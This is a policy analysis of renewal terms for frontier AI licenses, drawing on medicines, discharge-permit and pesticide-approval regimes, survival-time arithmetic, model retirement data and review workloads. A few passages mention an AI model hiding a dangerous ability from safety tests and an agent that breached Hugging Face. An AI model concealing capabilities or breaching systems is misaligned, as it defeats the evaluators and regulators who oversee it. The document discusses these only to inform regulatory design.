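The EU's medicines reform was not yet in force in 2026. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2025, and the European Parliament's health committee approved it on March 18, 2026. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *The 2026 pharma package* (2026), expected Parliament and the member states to give final approval in the autumn. The new rules are due to apply from 2028, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, so the five-year renewal remains in place until then.

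Supporters of open-ended AI licenses can cite the reform as a case of a safety regulator giving up routine renewal after long experience with it. But medicines regulators will still receive side-effect reports from doctors and companies, as well as regular safety updates from companies, and they can restrict or withdraw a medicine at any time. To copy the whole system for AI, a government would have to build comparable monitoring, which is harder than granting unlimited authorizations.

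### Discharge permits that outlive their terms

American factories and sewage plants need a permit to discharge pollutants into rivers, lakes and coastal waters. The Clean Water Act limits these permits to five years. A holder must apply to renew at least 180 days before the permit expires. According to EPA, if the application is complete, the old permit stays in force until the regulator decides, which is called administrative continuation.

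As a result, many permits stay in force past their end dates. The Colorado Sun (2025) cites a 2024 EPA analysis that put the national backlog at 22% and Colorado's at 81%, the highest of any state. Colorado classifies its permits differently and reports a lower figure. EPA counts a permit as backlogged only if the regulator hasn't replaced it 180 days after it expires (EPA, *NPDES Permit Status Reports*). The share of permits past their end dates must therefore be higher than 22%.

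If every renewal took equally long, and each new five-year term began when the regulator decided, a 22% backlog would mean, roughly, that decisions came two years after expiry. A typical five-year permit would then last about seven years. In practice, some permits are renewed on time and others wait far longer.

All states work under the same federal statute, but some keep up with permit renewals much better than others. In October 2024, Indiana had a backlog of 10 individual permits out of 1,132 (0.9%), while South Carolina had 253 out of 376 (67.3%), according to EPA's *FY 2024 End of Year NPDES Individual State-Issued Existing Permit Backlog* (2024). EPA had also fallen behind, with a backlog of 79 of the 172 individual permits it managed itself in New England (EPA, 2024). The five-year limit is therefore a poor guide to how often a regulator will actually review a permit, and staffing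 and management seem to matter more.

Setting targets has not eliminated the permit backlog either. EPA has tracked the backlog since 1999 and aimed to keep 90% of permits current, according to an archived EPA page. Twenty-five years later, the national backlog was more than twice the 10% that goal allowed. Oregon DEQ's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) shows that the state had cut its backlog by more than 30% since 2020 but still had 54% of its permits on administrative continuation.

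Oregon's environmental department warns that these old permits may not reflect updated water standards. A factory with a permit from 2015 may keep discharging under 2015 limits, even though a new applicant would face stricter ones. The backlog gives existing holders an advantage that grows whenever standards tighten. Similarly, an AI developer whose renewal was two years late could be running a model under safety tests that researchers had already shown to be inadequate.

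If expired discharge permits had not stayed in force until renewal, hundreds of sewage plants would have had to stop discharging or break the law. A legislature could reduce the harm from slow renewals without causing licenses to lapse by letting the regulator update key conditions while a renewal is pending, or by making new safety standards apply automatically to licenses that continue past their expiry date.

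### Pesticide approvals extended again and again

In the European Union, a company can sell a pesticide only if the European Commission has approved its active substance, the ingredient that kills the pest. The first approval lasts at most ten years, and a renewal at most 15, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Plant protection products* (2025). The Commission extends the existing approval if it can't decide on a renewal in time for reasons beyond the applicant's control.

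Unlike with American discharge permits, an official has to adopt each extension of a pesticide approval. This gives the Commission a chance to ask who caused the delay and how much longer the review needs, but extensions still became common. The Commission extended the approval of the fungicide dimoxystrobin seven times before refusing to renew it in 2023, according to PAN Europe's *Lessons from recent EU verdicts on pesticides* (2026). PAN Europe, a campaign group that was a party to the case, says delays can last up to ten years.

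Three environmental groups challenged the European Commission's refusal to reconsider its extensions of approvals for the weedkiller glyphosate and the fungicides dimoxystrobin and boscalid. Boscalid was on its fifth extension. On November 19, 2025, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission may not grant extensions automatically or systematically. Agence Europe's *EU General Court rules against automatic extension of approvals for active substances* (2025) reports that the judges regarded extensions as provisional and exceptional. They ruled on dimoxystrobin even though it had already lost its approval, to prevent the same unlawful practice in the future.

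The glyphosate case, the EU General Court's *Aurelia Stiftung v Commission* (2025), also concerned the condition that a delay must be beyond the applicant's control. This condition matters because each additional year on the market brings in revenue, so a company that expects a refusal has a reason to submit an incomplete application and answer questions slowly. PAN Europe's *EU Court severely limits the possibilities for the European Commission to extend* accuses the industry of doing this. PAN Europe opposes the industry, but the incentive is real, and a frontier developer earning billions from a model would have it too.

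A company whose substance is safe benefits from a prompt decision, because uncertainty about renewal makes planning harder. Glyphosate received a one-year extension in 2022 and a ten-year renewal in 2023, so an extension is not evidence that a substance is dangerous. But a regulator that extends every approval gives the same extra time to substances it will later refuse as to those it will later renew.

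Court rulings may not be enough to change the practice. PAN Europe's *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides* criticizes the Commission for continuing to propose extensions for numerous substances. Even if a court forbids automatic extensions, the regulator still needs enough scientists to finish its reviews on time. Legislators writing an AI statute could limit the number or total length of extensions and require the regulator to publish a safety finding with each one. They could also deny an extension to a developer that delayed its review by withholding test results.

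### How long would a problem survive?

The following model combines term length, review strictness and delays in reaching reviews. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for AI.

Suppose a serious problem arises at a random point in a license term of *T* years. The regulator can end the license only at a renewal review, and each review ends it with probability *q*. The first review comes *T*/2 years after the problem arises, on average. The regulator needs 1/*q* reviews on average to end the license, so the problem also lasts for another 1/*q* − 1 full terms. The average survival time is therefore:

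*T*/2 + *T*(1/*q* − 1) = *T*(1/*q* − 1/2)

With a one-year term and a 50% chance of ending the license at each review, the problem lasts 1.5 years on average. With an eight-year term and a 5% chance, it lasts 156 years. If the license is open-ended and the regulator revokes it at a constant yearly rate *h*, the average is 1/*h* years, or ten years at a rate of 0.1.

The probability *q* applies only to licenses with a serious problem, so it can be much higher than the overall refusal rate. If one license in 50 has a serious problem and the regulator refuses 1% of all renewals, always because of such a problem, then *q* is 50%. This is another reason a low refusal count doesn't prove that reviews are useless.

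In the model, a yearly review would have to end a problem license only about 10% of the time to match the open-ended license's ten years. A review every eight years would have to do so about 57% of the time. A short term can therefore make up for fairly weak reviews.

If each decision comes *B* years late and the next term starts only then, a problem lasts *B*/*q* years longer on average, because it continues through the delay at every review until one catches it. A two-year delay would add four years to the average for the one-year license in the example, raising it from 1.5 years to 5.5. If later reviews kept to their original dates, the delay would add only two years. A regulator that shortens its license terms without hiring staff could easily lose much of the benefit to delays.

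The formula for fixed-term licenses leaves out mid-term revocation, which makes them look worse than they are. Nearly every fixed-term system lets the regulator revoke a license before it expires. Adding that power gives these averages:

| License | No mid-term revocation | Yearly revocation rate of 0.05 | Yearly revocation rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year term, 50% chance at each review | 1.5 years | 1.4 years | 1.3 years |
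| Eight-year term, 5% chance at each review | 156 years | 17.7 years | 9.4 years |
| Open-ended | No end | 20 years | 10 years |

The 156 years fall to 9.4 if the regulator can revoke the eight-year license as readily as the open-ended one. At equal revocation rates, the fixed term always does at least slightly better, because it gives the regulator another chance to end the license.

But the revocation rates may differ, because officials who know that a renewal is coming may put off revocation, as some school authorizers may do. If the end date halved the revocation rate from 0.1 to 0.05, a problem would last 17.7 years under the eight-year license, compared with ten under the open-ended one. A long term with weak reviews could therefore be worse than no end date. The effect on the one-year license would be small, because the next review is never more than a year away.

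As a rough example using the charter-school figures, suppose that a fifth of schools were failing and that only failing schools closed. The 8.9% closure rate at renewal would then mean a *q* of about 45%, and a failing school would survive for almost nine years if it could close only at renewal. The mid-term rate of 2.4% would mean an *h* of 0.12, and a failing school would survive for just over eight years if it could close only mid-term. If it could close at either point, it would survive for a little over four years. These figures probably make mid-term review look more effective than it is, since many of the schools that closed mid-term did so for lack of money.

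The formula also treats each review as an independent chance to find the problem. That may be reasonable when a regulator missed something because its staff were busy, but less so when the test was at fault. If an AI model can hide a dangerous ability from a test, it can probably hide it from the same test next year. More frequent reviews would then add little until researchers developed a better test, and the problem could remain far longer than the formula predicts.

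## How renewal could work when models are replaced within months

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, and planned to remove it from ChatGPT on October 14. A one-year license to offer the model in ChatGPT would never come up for renewal. But OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5 through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their own products. A one-year license covering the model wherever it ran would still need renewing in April 2027.

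### How long models stay in service

OpenAI lists shutdown dates for its API, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates for the Claude models. The dates for ChatGPT come from OpenAI (2026), OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade*. The table counts from the release date for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and from the date in the API name for the other models, which can be a few days before release.

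| Model | Days in ChatGPT | Days in the developer's API | Renewals of a one-year model license |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 497 | 604 | One |
| GPT-5 | 190 | 491 | One |
| GPT-5.1 | 118 | 504 | One |
| GPT-5.2 | 183 | No end date by mid-November 2026 | At least one |
| GPT-5.5 | 174 | No end date by mid-November 2026 | At least one |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 365 | None |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 397 | One |
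| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 365 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 427 | One |

None of the models with a known end date would have lasted long enough to need renewal under a two-year license. Older models sometimes last longer. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is due to leave OpenAI's API in January 2027, after almost two and a half years.

A one-year term would end close to when many developers retire a model anyway. Anthropic has usually promised to keep a new model available for at least a year, and it retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly one year after the date in the model's name. Claude Opus 4 would have needed a renewal for its last 32 days. Few developers would prepare a full safety case for such a short extension, so a one-year license might lead them to retire old models slightly earlier.

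The law would have to define when a model has left service. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude models and set their own retirement dates, and OpenAI may let a customer pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its public shutdown. If the license covered only the developer's own API, a model could run elsewhere for months without a license.

Customers also need time to switch. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from the API, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. If a regulator wanted to give OpenAI's customers six months' notice before a one-year license expired, it would have to decide whether to renew after only six months of use. It could decide later if the law allowed a short extension for existing customers, but that extension shouldn't apply when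 the model is dangerous.

Users can make it difficult to retire a model, even when the developer wants to. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users said they needed more time and preferred the older model. A regulator that refused to renew a model's license could expect similar complaints, probably from people who had never heard of the licensing system.

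### How much changes during a license term

The best model also changes quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the top model on its index of AI capabilities kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. METR, an organization that tests frontier models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 it estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic were about four months, and the average since 2019 was about seven months.

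If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows over a license term of *T* months by a factor of:

2^(*T*/*d*)

| License term | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| One year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| Two years | 64 times | 11 times |
| Five years | 32,768 times | 380 times |

The larger figures come from multiplying out the trend and aren't forecasts. METR considers its current measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and 32,768 times 16 hours is about 250 years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long or what a time horizon of that length would mean. Time horizons also don't measure danger, because a model could get much better at office work without getting better at designing pathogens.

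The one-year figure is more useful. If the four-month trend continued for only one more year, a developer renewing its license in December 2027 could be selling models with eight times the time horizon of those the regulator examined in December 2026. Legislators could also set the review interval according to how much growth they would accept between reviews. To limit growth to a factor of four, they would need a review at least every eight months at the four-month rate, or every 14 months at the seven-month rate.

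This growth mostly concerns licenses for developers. A longer license for one model doesn't automatically permit a more capable model, although the developer can give the licensed model new tools or more computing power for each task.

### Licensing the model or the developer

When a license covers a single model, the regulator does nearly all its work before release. By the time of the first renewal, most customers may have moved to a successor that the regulator has already examined. Renewal would then mainly cover old models that people still use, and refusing it would do the developer little harm. For current models, the regulator would have to rely on the first review and on its power to suspend or revoke a license.

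A license for the developer would come up for renewal regularly, because companies last longer than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the fullest case for regulating developers. They argue that the law should apply to companies that spend heavily on frontier AI, for example more than $1 billion a year, and should consider the company's activities as a whole. They don't propose a license or a term, and they leave open how strict the rules should be.

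Some of their reasons affect what a renewal review would cover. A developer might fail to guard a valuable training method from a foreign government, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might use a powerful model internally without selling it. Two models might also be more dangerous together than separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company with a highly capable agent that wasn't trained on secret biology data and a weaker model that was. Regulators who license each model separately could miss that danger.

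They also point out that it is hard to say what counts as a new model, since developers fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software. A developer license largely avoids this problem. The company could report on all its systems at regular intervals and, between those reports, disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities or risk, even if it didn't call the result a new model.

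A company could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its research spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, labor and bankruptcy law. They also think such tricks would be easy to spot because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, which a spending threshold would miss. They accept that regulating large developers might then be inadequate, though they think it would still be necessary. A five-person company that fine-tuned an existing model to design toxins would need no developer license under a $1 billion threshold, so a licensing statute would need a separate rule for it.

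OpenAI's releases in 2026 show the main weakness of a developer license on its own. A one-year license issued to the company in January would have covered GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, the GPT-5.6 models and Astra, which has Critical-level cyber capabilities. The regulator would have had no scheduled decision to make about any of them. It could have asked at renewal how OpenAI had handled Astra, but customers would already have been using the model for months.

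So a developer license needs some check on individual releases, and a model license needs some way to cover the company. *Model Legislation*, the 2024 bill from the Center for AI Policy, relies heavily on release checks. In *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, Mowshowitz (2024) reads the bill as requiring separate permits for hardware, training, possession of model weights and deployment, and new permits for each model or substantial change. He asks whether officials would quickly approve trivial changes while making real decisions about dangerous ones. He also finds it unclear which additions would count as new "features" requiring another training permit.

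ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes automatic approval for some licenses to build applications on an already licensed model. A request would qualify if it was substantially similar to an existing license and brought no significant increase in capabilities, though it might still need approval from an industry-specific regulator. ControlAI doesn't extend the rule to licenses for training new models, but legislators might want to, because many releases are small improvements.

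Automatic approval could let a developer make a large change in small steps. If each model scored 10% higher than the one before, eight releases would more than double the score without any single release looking significant. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one it fully reviewed, not with its immediate predecessor.

### What an end date cannot recall

When other people already hold copies of a model's weights, as with Meta's LLaMa, an end date can't remove those copies. If the license for a published model expired, the developer could take down its download page, and the law could stop cloud companies in the same country from offering the model. But anyone with a copy could keep running it on private hardware, or in a country that didn't recognize the license. They could also fine-tune it into a model the regulator had never seen.

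Suppose a regulator grants one-year licenses to two equally capable models, one hosted on the developer's servers and one published, and nine months later researchers find that both can help a novice make a nerve agent. The regulator could suspend the hosted model that week, or at worst refuse to renew its license three months later. Neither step would remove the existing copies of the published model, so the decision to allow publication would in practice be permanent, even though the license had an end date.

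The regulator should therefore treat publishing a model's weights as a permanent decision from the start. It could decide on publication separately from hosted access, since Mark and Scher describe approval for training, for releasing weights and for API access as distinct steps. One cautious arrangement would license a model for hosted use for six months, then let the developer apply to publish its weights. This would give people time to find dangerous uses while the developer could still fix the model or withdraw it. Independent researchers and small companies that rely on published weights would have to wait, and a model might be out of date by the time they got it.

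Some of the bill's criteria would be nearly impossible to meet after a model is published. According to Mowshowitz, the Center for AI Policy would have the regulator judge an applicant's plans to monitor a deployed system, shut it down if necessary, and stop later changes, such as fine-tuning, from making it more dangerous. A developer can't do any of these things for a copy on someone else's computer.

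Legislators could go further and restrict possession of dangerous models, which would make running an old copy illegal. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such restrictions would pose serious risks to personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Chips that need repeated authorization could stop only the copies running on them. Once a dangerous model has spread, spending on stronger cyber defenses and protection against pandemics may do more than any license.

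A hosted model also needs some protection after retirement. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again. Those weights would still be worth stealing after the license ended, so the duty to guard them should last as long as the developer keeps them. A model that returns to service after several years should undergo a new review against current attack methods.

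### What should start a review

A review can start on a fixed date, when a developer releases a new model, or when tests show that capabilities have grown by a certain amount.

Fixed renewal dates are the easiest to enforce because they are clear and the developer can't postpone them by disputing a test result. But a fixed date may fall a week before a major release, when the regulator can examine only an old model, or eleven months after one. Fixed dates work best for reviewing ongoing matters such as security, staffing and incident handling.

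If each new model triggers a review, the regulator examines the product that people are about to use. But the rule then depends heavily on how it defines a new model. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows how hard that definition would be to write. OpenAI's API offers a model called "chat-latest," and the company replaced the version behind that name in June, August and October 2026. A license tied to names would not have triggered a review for any of these changes.

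On September 25, OpenAI also fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna received images. The fix improved the models' performance on visual tasks, including operating a computer, but their names stayed the same. OpenAI advised customers who used images to rerun their tests. Few people would call this repair a new model, but a regulator that had tested the faulty version would have underestimated what the models could do.

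A capability trigger would start a review when a model performed much better than the last one the regulator had examined, whatever the model was called. Developers could release minor updates quickly, but a large improvement would trigger a review even if it came from better software around the same weights. Until it was rewritten in February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy had a similar trigger, which called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in effective computation, or after six months' worth of improvements to an existing model.

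Training computation alone would be a poor substitute for measured capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding. They think it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. Models like o1-mini also do better with more time to work on a problem, and training computation doesn't measure that improvement.

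But a capability trigger depends on tests that someone has to choose, run and keep up to date. If the developer runs them, it has a reason not to test thoroughly. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that laws that apply only to models with known dangerous properties would discourage developers from investigating and disclosing those properties. A model might also hide an ability during a test. And if the best models already score nearly 100%, the test won't detect further gains.

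A statute could combine these triggers, since their weaknesses mostly don't overlap. It might require a review after twelve months, after a fourfold gain on a list of tests, or before the developer publishes weights, whichever comes first. The twelve-month deadline would still require a review if the tests had stopped registering progress, and the capability trigger would require one sooner if a model improved greatly in the first month.

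### Reviews that already run on a schedule

Several laws and proposals already make developers look at their risks repeatedly, though most don't make permission depend on the result.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the state in writing. A further report is due whenever a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers that break these rules can be penalized up to $1 million per violation, but none of the reports needs the state's approval.

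The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. A company that signs it gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks, and updates the report if something seriously undermines the original safety case. The company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip one of these updates if nothing relevant has changed, if a more capable model will replace the current one within a month, or if the model is about as safe as another that has already passed a full assessment.

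That exception for models about to be replaced would suit renewal well. A developer whose model had only a few weeks left could get a short extension instead of preparing a full application. The law would have to make the extension end on the planned retirement date. Otherwise, a developer could prolong the extension by repeatedly announcing successors and delaying them.

The Center for AI Policy's bill has the shortest interval. As Mowshowitz describes it, developers of "medium-concern" systems would test them every month. If a system scored 80% on any listed benchmark, the developer would have to report the result and stop training, and the system would then count as high-concern and need permits. The regulator would reconsider the high-concern thresholds by September 1 each year. Monthly tests are practical only if they are largely automatic, and the benchmarks might fall behind the models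 even with yearly updates.

A licensing law could use these cycles instead of requiring separate paperwork. A developer might submit the quarterly summaries it already prepares for California, and the regulator would read four of them at renewal. But companies would probably write more guardedly if they could lose their license over what the summaries disclosed.

### How many reviews at once

The number of reviews under way at a steady pace equals the number of applications per year multiplied by the length of each review in years:

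reviews under way = applications per year × review length in years

A regulator reviewing 24 models a year would have about two reviews under way at any time if each took 30 days, and 36 if each took 18 months. With six people working full time on each review, it would need 12 reviewers in the first case and 216 in the second.

Twenty-four models a year is roughly what a single busy developer produces. OpenAI released eight general-purpose models through its API between July 9 and October 26, 2026: three versions of GPT-5.6, three of GPT-6 and two of GPT-6.1. That is about 27 a year, or about 21 if the count runs from July 1 to mid-November. The count excludes image and speech models. It also excludes the specialized cybersecurity and biology models that a safety regulator might want to examine most closely.

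If five to ten developers all released models at that pace, the load would be much heavier.

| Models per year | 30-day reviews | 90-day reviews | 18-month reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (one busy developer) | 2 under way | 6 | 36 |
| 120 (five developers) | 10 | 30 | 180 |
| 240 (ten developers) | 20 | 59 | 360 |

These are high estimates, because some developers release fewer models and many releases are smaller versions of a model that the regulator has already seen. OpenAI released its eight models on only five days. If the regulator reviewed models released on the same day together, the company would have needed about 17 reviews a year instead of 27. But group releases also create bursts of work. OpenAI released two models on September 22 and another a week later, so staff hired for the average load would have fallen behind that month.

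The formula assumes that the regulator finishes as many reviews as it starts. If it received 24 applications a year and could complete only 20, the backlog would grow by four each year, and each new applicant would wait longer than the last. American regulators have fallen behind on discharge permits for decades, even though the permit holders change slowly.

The time available to test frontier models before release has ranged from days to months. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its 2023 release, while some staff and outside groups got only days with later OpenAI models. One tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its 2025 release. More recently, 27 days passed between OpenAI's warning that Astra might be at the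 Critical level and the start of Astra's release.

A 30-day review would fit current practice, but that practice may reflect competition more than how much testing a model needs. An 18-month review would be thorough but almost useless for most models. It would last longer than GPT-5's entire time in OpenAI's API, from release to shutdown.

Legal paperwork can take longer than the tests. Mark and Scher warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. They estimate that one paperwork requirement takes 208 days, which is longer than GPT-5.5 was due to spend in ChatGPT. That delay is tolerable if it happens once, when the agency designs its application forms. If each of 24 yearly applications waited 208 days, about 14 would be waiting at any time. The agency would also struggle to change its questions quickly when researchers discovered a new kind of risk. Congress could exempt the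 agency from some of these procedures or write the first set of requirements into the statute.

Renewing developer licenses would add very little work. If ten developers held one-year licenses and each renewal review took 60 days, the agency would have fewer than two reviews under way on average. Nearly all the work would come from checking releases, so the agency's budget would depend far more on how a major release is defined than on how long developer licenses last.

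### A yearly license with a check on major releases

One possible law would combine a one-year license for each frontier developer with a separate check on its major releases:

1. At renewal, the developer shows that it can secure its weights, test its models, control their internal use and respond to incidents. It also accounts for what happened with its models during the year.
2. Before a major release, the developer submits a safety case and gives the regulator access to the model. The regulator has 30 days to decide.
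3. A release is major if the model is much more capable than the last one the regulator fully reviewed, if the developer has trained it for a dangerous field such as virology or hacking, or if the developer plans to publish its weights. Other releases need only a notice.
4. The regulator can suspend any model at any time if it finds evidence of serious danger.

Under this design, a regulator would have had to make a decision about Astra before its release and another about OpenAI as a company within the year. Minor updates would go ahead without delay. The design has several weaknesses, though.

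A 30-day check may be too short. If some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities took testers two months to find, a check of that length would have missed them, and newer models are harder to test. The regulator could approve a release in stages, starting with a few hundred known customers and widening access after another 60 days. OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organizations first. But the regulator would still learn late about problems that appear only when millions of people use a model.

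Some of the most serious risks involve unreleased models. The agent that breached Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased model, so a check on releases would not have covered it. The developer license would have to require a company to give notice when it starts using a much more capable model internally, and inspectors would need access to that model. This would be more intrusive than checking products and would probably raise the strongest complaints about trade secrets.

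The design would also give officials more chances to demand favors, since a developer with six major releases a year would need six approvals in addition to its renewal. Published criteria and access to a court wouldn't help much if the developer would rather concede quietly than lose a month to a competitor.

Refusing to renew a developer license may also be too severe a penalty to use. It would shut down every product of a company like OpenAI, including models that nobody considers dangerous, and a regulator would almost never do that. The regulator would need smaller penalties at renewal, such as a freeze on new releases or a six-month license with conditions. A freeze would hurt a company whose rivals replace their best models every few weeks, but existing customers would keep their service.

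Once major releases have their own check, there is less reason for the developer license to expire every year, because the regulator would already be making decisions as capabilities grow eightfold. A three-year license with a compulsory yearly review would give investors more security and require fewer renewals, and the regulator could still freeze releases after a bad review. A one-year term would be easier to defend at the start, when the regulator would know little about the companies and might have set its release criteria badly.

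Finally, the law has to specify what happens when the regulator misses its 30-day deadline. An understaffed or hostile agency could block a model without giving a reason if silence counted as refusal. But if silence counted as approval, developers could improve their chances by submitting safety cases too long and confusing to review in time. The law could instead let the developer start a limited hosted release on day 31, because the regulator could still stop it. The developer would have to wait for an actual decision before publishing the weights.
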